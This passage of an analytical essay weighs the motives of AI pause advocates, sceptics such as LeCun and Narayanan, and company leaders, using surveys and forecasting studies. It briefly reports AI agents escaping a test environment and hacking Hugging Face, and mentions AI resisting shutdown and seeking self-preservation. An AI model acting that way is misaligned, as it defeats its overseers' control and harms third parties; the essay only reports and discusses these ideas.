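But the billion dollars funded work on AI risk in general, most of which isn't campaigning for a pause. PauseAI's spending of under $600,000 in three years would be less than 0.06 per cent of that total. lukeprog, who works on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, writes that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from people working quietly for years. lukeprog also writes that public argument is only a small part of what is needed, which would be a strange opinion for somebody funding a public panic.

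The dates don't fit the theory of a donor-funded plot very well either. FTX collapsed in November 2022, four months before the pause letter. In 2001, three years before Facebook existed, Yudkowsky published a long work on how to make AI friendly, so Moskovitz's money can't have given him the idea. The money may have helped spread it, since a donor can pay people who already agree with him to work full time. Funding can therefore explain why the public hears so much about a belief without explaining why people hold it.

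What people fear is also some evidence against Sacks's claim that the distrust is artificial. In October 2026, Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quoted polling by David Shor in which 80 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64 per cent thought it could threaten humanity's survival. Donors may have contributed to the fear about survival, but more voters expected job losses, even though the donations that Weiss-Blatt traced were for work on existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi also found in experiments that headlines about extinction changed people's views by only a fraction of a point.

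Politico's article suggested that the same network might benefit the leading AI companies, some of which have ties to it, while Sacks accuses the network of turning the public against AI. Open Philanthropy's grants might conceivably do both, but they would be a poor investment for someone trying to do either.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also questioned the motives of safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the groups replied that Sacks and OpenAI were trying to intimidate their critics. Their reply is also an accusation about motive, and it needs evidence as much as Kwon's does.

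Critics also charge that fear of AI is a religion. The Polish article *Dolina Krzemowa nagle przestraszyła się AI* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley church that trades in fear and hope, whose preachers used to promise paradise and now predict the end of the world. It mainly criticises executives who raised billions before they began signing warnings, but other critics say similar things about pause advocates.

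This charge doesn't combine easily with the one about money, because if Yudkowsky is a prophet, he believes what he says and isn't pretending to please donors. MIRI's clause on military attacks fits sincere belief better than greed, since a group that wanted to please as many donors as possible would surely have left it out.

Calling pause advocacy a religion is therefore best understood as a criticism of how its supporters reason, and a fair test is whether any evidence could change their minds. Pause advocates do reasonably well on this test, but not perfectly. MIRI would review its agreement every three years and let officials adjust the limits, but its summary doesn't describe a result that would show superintelligence to be safe. Koppel's 1 per cent rule is harder to satisfy than it looks, because no experiment could establish that the chance of something unprecedented is below 1 per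 cent. He could reasonably reply that engineers tolerate far less risk than that in a bridge, and that AI developers should have to prove their case, but this still means that no likely discovery would change his conclusion. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed reject the prediction of catastrophe, so "religion" describes them poorly.

### Rivals buying time

Critics accuse AI companies that support a slowdown either of being behind and wanting the leaders to wait for them, or of being ahead and wanting to stay there. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* makes the second accusation against Amodei and Altman, saying they want a "cartel" whose rules would be too expensive for smaller competitors. This regulatory capture theory doesn't fit every proposal. A limit at the level of the best existing model, for example, would let weaker companies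 catch up.

Zvi rejects the charge that the warnings are marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture. He argues that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking. This is a good argument if companies do discourage them. But more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Gold reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, so companies can't be discouraging every kind of warning.

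Elon Musk's motives are the hardest to interpret. On 9 March 2023, a company called X.AI registered in Nevada with Musk as its director. The pause letter is dated 22 March, and Fortune (2023) named him among its signatories on 29 March. The press found the registration in April, Musk announced xAI in July, and its first chatbot, Grok, appeared in November.

The dates show that Musk was setting up a competitor to OpenAI when he joined others in asking OpenAI to stop. Readers couldn't have learned this from their letter, which lists him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture also ran AI companies, but they signed under those companies' names, so readers could take their interest into account.

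The dates don't show that Musk signed to catch up. A founder who feared what OpenAI might build would have had reason both to ask it to stop and to start a company he trusted more. Musk had also been worried for years. In 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to keep AI beneficial, months before he helped found OpenAI and eight years before xAI. So xAI can't explain why he began to worry, though it might explain why he favoured a pause.

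A pause would have helped Musk only a little. The Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and Zvi Mowshowitz expected companies to spend the time collecting data and improving the models they already had. xAI released Grok eight months after the company was registered, and Grok still scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own published tests.

The pause would also have required no sacrifice from Musk, who had no model close to GPT-4. He could have hired staff, bought chips and trained his first systems without breaking the letter's terms. Kayser-Bril's complaint that Musk ignored the moratorium he had asked for is therefore weaker than it sounds. But the lack of sacrifice also makes his signature *cheap talk*, a statement that a liar could make as easily as an honest person. If, say, 70 per cent of frightened founders in his position would have signed, and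 60 per cent of founders who only wanted to catch up, the signature would be only about 1.2 times as likely from a frightened founder as from an opportunist. Musk could have made it more informative by announcing X.AI when he signed and promising that it would stop at the same limit.

None of this casts doubt on the motives of Vardi, Reiner or Winfield, who signed before the press had found the registration and had no part in Musk's company. Baeza-Yates thought the famous names would give the letter more impact, but wanting a celebrity's help doesn't mean sharing his motives. Anyone who claims that the letter itself was a trick to delay OpenAI needs evidence about the institute's staff, who wrote it. Musk's $10 million gift, made eight years earlier, is a reason to look for that evidence but not a substitute for it.

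## What AI sceptics mean, and what they want

Jerry Kaplan and Yann LeCun are both called sceptics, but they disagree about what AI can do. Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks AI may already have reached something like AGI, while LeCun thinks today's methods will never produce AGI. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan tells Mounk that the risk of extinction is "made-up" and likens it to the risk of an alien landing.

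The term "AI sceptic" covers at least four positions, and someone who holds one may reject the others. An analyst needs to know which position a sceptic holds before asking about motives, because different people stand to gain from each.

### Four kinds of doubt

LeCun doubts the method behind large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI used in chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. In October 2026 he granted that this works very well for coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). But he said that most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict than language. He wants to build *world models*, which predict the result of an action, so that a machine can compare several actions before choosing one. His design, JEPA, reduces a video scene to a summary and predicts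 the next summary rather than every pixel, as French Tech Journal explains. It could therefore ignore the leaves blowing beside a road and still predict that a lorry will keep coming.

LeCun is trying to build human-level AI, so he doesn't think it's impossible. His stated goal is to build machines that understand the physical world and to keep a small group of companies from controlling them. Gary Marcus also doubts that LLMs are enough for human-level AI. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, mainly because he thinks LLMs are unreliable. He doesn't share LeCun's dislike of regulation. In May 2023, he testified alongside Altman at a Senate hearing and asked for a government agency to oversee AI.

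In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. In their view, a new ability in a laboratory changes little until somebody turns it into a product, organisations buy it, and people rearrange their work around it. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

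Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions and make society resilient enough to cope, and they have founded a non-profit, STABL, to study the bottlenecks. They could reasonably object to the label "sceptic". They are also a little unfair to others when they say many AI chief executives ignore bottlenecks. They link that claim to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which discusses several.

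Other critics say talk of AGI serves corporate power. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a related case in a 2024 paper. Gebru and Torres say nobody can properly test a machine that has no defined purpose, and they want engineers to build well-defined tools instead. All four think grand talk about the future helps companies gain money and influence while real people suffer from biased software and badly paid data work. They want the public to be able to refuse such systems.

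These critics don't necessarily welcome Narayanan and Kapoor as allies. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, argued against the word "normal" in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She contrasted the word with the title of the pair's previous book, *AI Snake Oil*. Comparing AI to electricity won't reassure someone who thinks schools are buying a fraud.

David Sacks and Jensen Huang believe that AI is powerful, but that its dangers are overblown and rules would do harm. They would describe their goals as prosperity, an American lead over China and AI that everyone can use. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that the way to make AI safe is to develop it in the open.

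Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, shares their view of the danger but has a different aim. In *Dear AI Companies*, he wants AI companies to behave like ordinary businesses that explain what a product is good for and justify its cost. He says the companies' warnings damage the mental health of tens of millions of people. He doesn't ask for fewer rules. He argues that a company that believed its own warnings would have to stop, but this argument leaves out the race that Amodei uses to justify carrying on.

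| Position | What would count against it | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods won't reach human level | A system based on LLMs that copes with unfamiliar physical tasks as well as a person does | Companies that sell other methods, such as LeCun's AMI Labs |
| AI will spread slowly | Whole industries reorganising around a new model within a year or two | Researchers who study how organisations adopt AI |
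| Talk of AGI serves corporate power | Attention and money for present harms growing along with talk of AGI | Academics and campaigners who work on present harms |
| Danger is overblown and rules would do harm | Serious harm that ordinary precautions failed to prevent, or rules that reduced harm cheaply | Chip makers, investors and AI developers |

A new model that writes excellent software would count slightly against LeCun's view, have little bearing on Narayanan's claim and help Huang sell chips. "The sceptics were wrong again" is therefore too vague to be useful unless the speaker names a sceptic and a claim.

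### The usual accusations

Critics say sceptics want attention. Some surely enjoy it, but that can't explain why they chose doubt, since a confident prediction of doom attracts at least as much. A better test is whether a sceptic ever turns down a flattering audience. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this "strange" and told their new admirers that they might not have understood the thesis, even though a book planned for 2027 gave the pair a reason to keep those readers happy. The rebuke probably did them little harm, but people who only wanted a following would have been more likely to claim that GPT-5 had proved them right.

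Another charge is that sceptical scholars resent a method that succeeded without their ideas. It is most plausible for people such as Bender and Marcus, who had spent their careers on language and the mind. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Envy of ChatGPT can't explain that argument, though language models had already begun to take over Bender's field. But a linguist would also be the first to notice if a machine were using words without understanding them, so resentment and expertise lead to the same opinion. The charge applies equally to pause advocates such as Yudkowsky, who has been writing about the dangers of powerful AI for over twenty years and would also find it painful to have been wrong.

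Accusations about financial motives need more care than they usually get. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* defends the view that AI is a normal technology, yet the post was sponsored by an AI company, Mechanize, which used the sponsorship to recruit people to build "the most exciting technology of our time". Mechanize's money would have explained an enthusiastic post much better than a sceptical one.

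Huang's opinion does match his financial interest, since the limits on chips in MIRI's draft agreement would hurt Nvidia's sales. He has reason to say that AI is safe whether or not it is, so readers can learn almost nothing about the danger from his reassurance. They also can't conclude that he is lying, since after thirty years of selling chips without a catastrophe, he may honestly regard AI as the next product. A reporter could learn more by asking him about independent safety tests for AI models that wouldn't affect chip sales. If he objects to those as strongly as to limits on chips, lost chip sales are a poor explanation of his views.

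LeCun's critics say he has a stake in open models, which he defended for years while Meta was giving its own models away. He is a good test case because his interests have changed more than any other sceptic's.

### LeCun before, during and after Meta

In October 2013, LeCun, a professor at New York University, publicly attacked a start-up for exaggerating what its AI could do, and warned that hype had killed AI several times in the previous five decades. He had seen this himself, because neural networks, his own subject, had twice gone out of fashion. Facebook (now Meta) did not hire him until two months later, so he disliked big claims about AI before he had Meta's interests to defend.

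At Meta, LeCun came to argue that LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. He published his plan for world models in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. In 2025 he said on a podcast that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Meta was then spending billions on LLMs, and Zuckerberg was promising everyone a personal superintelligence, so LeCun was telling the public that his employer's main strategy would not work.

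Suppose 60 per cent of chief scientists who believed this would have said it in public, compared with 10 per cent of those who didn't believe it. He would then be six times as likely to say it if he believed it. His support for open models is much weaker evidence of sincerity, because Meta profited from that view.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to build world models. In April 2026, while lecturing at Brown University, he said it was "complete BS" to count on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). By then his own company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion, so a claim that had been awkward for Meta now helped his business. *LeCun at RAISE* (French Tech Journal, 2026) reports that in July he said LLMs can pass the bar exam but are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video. His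 language may have become harsher because he now has a rival product to sell, or because he no longer risks embarrassing an employer.

His opinion of LLMs stayed the same when his interests reversed. It is hard to argue that AMI Labs made him doubt LLMs, since he founded the company because he already doubted them. He also kept his preference for openness after leaving Meta. He now advises Project Tapestry, which aims to train a large model on data from many countries and companies without any of them handing over their data.

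His interests may still have influenced him. Even at Meta he had a professional stake in world models, since they were his idea and competed with LLMs for money and staff. His claim that JEPA will succeed where LLMs fail deserves the closest scrutiny, because AMI Labs depends on it. Brown University's report says that investors "seem to be coming around" to his view. But $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of the hundreds of billions that LeCun says the industry has bet on LLMs, and a cautious investor might put that much into an idea he thought would probably fail.

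At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he argued that LLMs are too limited to threaten humanity, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). That argument would no longer apply if AMI Labs succeeded, because his own machines would not have those limits. He also argues that engineers can give such machines fixed objectives and guardrails that they can't override, but nobody has tried this on a machine as capable as a person. This belief is also convenient for him, because he is trying to build such machines.

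LeCun explains other people's views by their connections as readily as his critics explain his. He pointed out to Forlini that Amodei's sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. He told his Paris audience that the warnings are partly a way for the people who issue them to wrap themselves in ethics. He may be right that vanity plays a part, but Amodei's family ties are no better evidence of his beliefs than LeCun's ties to AMI Labs are of LeCun's.

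### When sceptics turn out to be wrong

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a "GPT-5000". Within two years ordinary chatbots could answer such questions. In 2023 he argued that long answers were bound to go wrong. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability

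(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of an error at each word, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 words has almost no chance. The arithmetic is right, but an answer can recover from an error. A model that runs its own code can find a mistake and fix it, and models now write working programs far longer than this formula predicts.

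AI's progress surprised forecasters and AI experts as well as sceptics. In 2025 AI systems performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In 2022 AI experts took part in a forecasting tournament with *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. A review in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to test results that AI went on to achieve.

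A sceptic's failed prediction is almost no evidence of bad faith. A dishonest sceptic privately expects AI to succeed but says it will fail. He would be wrong more often than an honest sceptic only if he could foresee AI's progress better than honest people could, and in 2022 hardly anyone foresaw it. Suppose 80 per cent of honest sceptical predictions failed and 85 per cent of dishonest ones. A dishonest prediction would then be only 1.06 times as likely to fail as an honest one, so a failure would barely raise the probability that the sceptic was dishonest. Making a checkable prediction may even be a slight sign of sincerity, because someone who only wants to protect an interest is safer being vague.

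LeCun's failed predictions count against his judgement and are a reason to trust his next forecast about LLMs less. How he responds to those failures is better evidence of whether he is acting in good faith. He could deny having made a prediction, change the test without saying so, or explain what he has learned.

LeCun does fairly well by this standard. He admits that LLMs are good at code and mathematics, and he told his audience in Seoul that understanding language "turns out to be easy" while understanding the real world doesn't. This idea is much older than the failure, which suggests he isn't just moving the goalposts. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers play board games than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. LeCun's remaining tests are less satisfactory because they are all or nothing. He asks for a car that can drive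 itself anywhere, so the driverless taxis that already carry passengers in several cities don't count even as partial progress.

Other sceptics have adjusted in different ways. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a sudden break, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. Such a break would change his mind, though people could argue for years about what counts as one. A critic told Hanania that measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show exponential growth in AI's abilities. Hanania replied that such graphs can mislead, and that people who think AI is normal look at market indicators instead. Markets are reasonable to check, but they measure what investors and customers expect or buy, so they can't show that an ability on METR's graph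 isn't real.

Events can also leave both sides more certain. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns", because the agents had done what they were asked and the engineers had designed the environment badly. An OpenAI safety researcher has also named the companies' poor grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm. But pause advocates fear that a capable machine will do damage while carrying out an ordinary task, so LeCun may be right about the cause and still give them no reason to worry less.

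### Informed people who still disagree

If sceptics held their views only because they hadn't heard the arguments, or didn't want to hear them, a long and careful discussion should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried such a discussion in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

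The institute recruited nine superforecasters and two experts who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. It also recruited 11 experts who were worried. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers are due by 2030 and would change people's minds about the longer-term risk.

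At the start, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10 per cent and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Even the worried group's small shift had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4.

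The cruxes help explain why the groups moved so little. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI could operate independently in dangerous ways, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The institute also gave an example of a useful crux for a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a warning sign will appear by 2030. If it does, he will raise his estimate to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, he will lower it to 0.41 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is about 1. He takes the warning sign seriously enough to more than triple his estimate, but it would still be far below 25 per cent. A critic who saw only that he remained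 a sceptic might call him stubborn, even though he had said in advance how much he would change his estimate.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

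These results count against the claim that AI sceptics are in denial. Someone in denial would avoid the subject, but the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute kept its quotations anonymous, so the sceptics had little need to protect their public reputations. Some of them said that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high.

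The study involved only 22 people, and Open Philanthropy, which spends heavily on AI risk, paid for it and helped to choose the worried participants. Superforecasters who volunteer for weeks of discussion are probably more open-minded than most people who argue about AI on X. The study shows that well-informed people can disagree enormously in good faith, but we can't conclude from it that LeCun or Huang is doing so.

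*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference. The 111 who replied fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, so LeCun's doubt was ordinary among the experts who answered. While 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought those risks overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position, but neither "sceptic" nor "doomer" describes it.

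Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the claim that advanced AI would seek things like self-preservation because they help with almost any final goal. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that just 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

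The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject. Those researchers also knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than the other respondents did, so a sceptic could equally say that worry comes from not knowing how AI works. Field then asked people to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and found no clear change in their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the forecasters also barely changed their views after spending weeks on the arguments.

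In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the risk of human extinction from AI. Among the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight didn't change their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers' reaction fits Field's theory, since hearing the argument made them more worried. But after the talk, the people who knew most about the subject tended to give lower estimates than the newcomers, which is the opposite of what Field found.

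The evidence is weak because Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and the audience had chosen to come. Their median estimate was about 50 per cent before he began, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023, so there can't have been many sceptics in the room to persuade.

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, offers a simpler explanation. He told Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* that AI is changing so many parts of society at once that nobody can be very confident about where it will lead. He thinks this is one reason people disagree so spectacularly, even about fairly basic things. If he is right, we should expect a wide range of honest opinion, and an analyst doesn't need a hidden motive to explain a sceptic's surprising view.

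## Comparing people who stand to gain with people who do not

Honest people disagree about AI, but some of those who disagree may not be honest. One way to look for the influence of money is to compare people who would gain from a claim with people who wouldn't. If a fee per operation makes a surgeon recommend more knee replacements, she should recommend more than surgeons on a flat salary do, and more than she did before the hospital began paying her per operation.

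Both comparisons can be applied to AI. If commercial interest produces the warnings about extinction, people with no AI to sell should rarely give them, and AI companies' founders should have started giving them only once they had a company to promote. Alexander makes both comparisons and concludes that the advertising, distraction and regulatory capture theories are all "clearly false". The evidence is good, but it counts against some of these theories more than others.

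### What researchers with nothing to sell think

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced the latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 per cent replied. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. Alexander says most of them were academics with no tie to a company.

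The researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

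Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That is a good reason not to treat the median answer of 10 per cent as a forecast, but to judge motives we only need to know how common the fear is. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent extends from the median answer to the top quarter. He is more worried than a typical researcher, but many people who have never sold an AI model are just as worried.

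This limits how much his interest could explain. Half of the researchers in the survey put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so even if every Anthropic employee did the same, about half of them would presumably have done so without the job.

Developers' habit of promising cures and warning of disaster in the same speech also looks less suspicious when compared with the views of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

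Alexander goes further and says people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. The survey can't establish this. The leading companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names, so their staff are probably under-represented. In the 2023 round, academics and people in industry both gave medians of at least 5 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. So the fear wasn't confined to industry, but the two groups may not have been equally worried, since one median could have been 5 per cent and the other 10. "Industry" also includes many people whose employers would gain nothing from the warnings.

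### How far to trust the survey

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not reply, and they may have been less worried about AI than those who did. A reader raised this objection in response to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). We can calculate how large the bias would have to be.

Suppose that only 20 per cent of all the researchers would put the risk at 10 per cent or more. To supply 51 per cent of the answers, they would need to have been *k* times as likely to reply as their colleagues, where

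0.2*k* / (0.2*k* + 0.8) = 0.51.

This gives a *k* of about 4.2. If the true share were a third, *k* would be about 2.1.

A fourfold difference seems unlikely, because in 2023 the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. A twofold difference is harder to rule out, but even then a third of researchers would share the fear that is supposedly promoted to sell chatbots.

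Another worry is that the researchers who replied belong to the same social circle as the companies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* draws attention to the survey's connection with effective altruism, and AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy. But in 2023 only about 10 per cent of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject a little or very little gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. They probably didn't get their answers from a company like Anthropic, which eases the worry about their motives, but their forecasts probably aren't very good either.

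Wording can make a great difference in surveys like this. In the 2024 round, researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but to be able to take over every *occupation* only by 2098, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Answers to the extinction question seem steadier. In the earlier rounds, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 per cent or more ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the version. But every version mentioned extinction, which may have suggested the idea to respondents.

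In a different survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any worry, and according to Portfolio only 3 per cent put existential risk first. The results are compatible, because someone can think extinction fairly possible and still worry more about fraud. Priorities were similar in the AI Impacts survey, where 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that spreads falsehoods and 46 per cent saw it in powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the species. A researcher could agree with that and still answer 10 per cent, because the main question has no deadline.

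When judging motives, it matters whether someone has only given an estimate or has also chosen to emphasise it. A professor who types "10" into a survey box isn't campaigning, whereas Amodei has brought the subject up himself in essays and interviews for years. The survey shows that his estimate is fairly ordinary, but it can't show whether he would talk about it as much if he didn't run an AI company.

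### People who campaign without a company

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are a better comparison for how much Amodei emphasises the danger, because they talk about it at least as much as he does. Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, calls the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

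Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google for ten years until 2023, so this is true of him only since then. The correction helps Alexander's case, since Hinton's warnings became louder when he gave up that job. Bengio also began to campaign in 2023. He now has donors to persuade, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit to develop safer AI, two years after he began giving the warnings.

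Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He and Yoshua Bengio both have some interest in the matter, since both get a lot of attention and a government research institute may get a larger budget if ministers are frightened. But the comparison only requires people who lack the particular interest that the theory names. A theory about Anthropic's share price can't explain Bengio's warnings. A critic can say that Bengio wants fame instead, but the critic then needs a new theory for every new witness, and evidence for each theory.

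People who have influenced each other should not be counted as separate witnesses. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of catastrophe before 2050. Some thought it low, and others said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, 60 to 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. They would seem to gain nothing from frightening people about ChatGPT, but colleagues at one university have probably discussed the subject, so their answers are not independent. Hinton and Bengio have also known each other for decades. Friends can pass on mistakes as well as truths, so the agreement between the two is better evidence that they are sincere than that AI is dangerous.

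### Companies that don't warn

The heads of several of the largest companies that sell AI have played down fears about it. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, called the idea of an all-powerful AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Huang told the *New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". If frightening people were good advertising for AI, we would expect most companies that sell it to do so.

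Zuckerberg seems to have thought such fears were bad for business. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook might harm the world.

A critic can answer that these companies don't all have the same interest. A start-up needs to look special in a way that Amazon doesn't. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so it can profit from their frightening reputation while Nadella stays cheerful. Meta was giving its models away, so the licences that Altman suggested would have hurt it, and the regulatory capture theory would lead us to expect Zuckerberg to play down the danger.

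The silence of the big companies therefore counts against the advertising theory more than against the capture theory. It still causes the capture theory some trouble. Microsoft publicly supported licences for the most capable models in May 2023, within weeks of Nadella's remark, so a company can ask for licences without its chief executive predicting doom. (Microsoft wasn't entirely consistent, since its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed that month's statement on extinction.)

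The test also weakens the case of people who accuse only the worried of having a motive. Nadella, Bezos, Huang and Zuckerberg all had a good deal to gain from keeping customers and regulators calm, and all four were less worried than the median researcher. Four executives are too few to prove anything, and a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or lower, so calm doesn't require a financial motive. But anyone who treats Amodei's interest as evidence against his warnings should treat Huang's reassurances the same way.

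### Before there was anything to sell

In 1951, long before there was an AI industry, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. But a founder could have adopted this idea when it became useful, so the founders' own early statements are better evidence.

| Founder | Early statement | His interest at the time |
|---|---|---|
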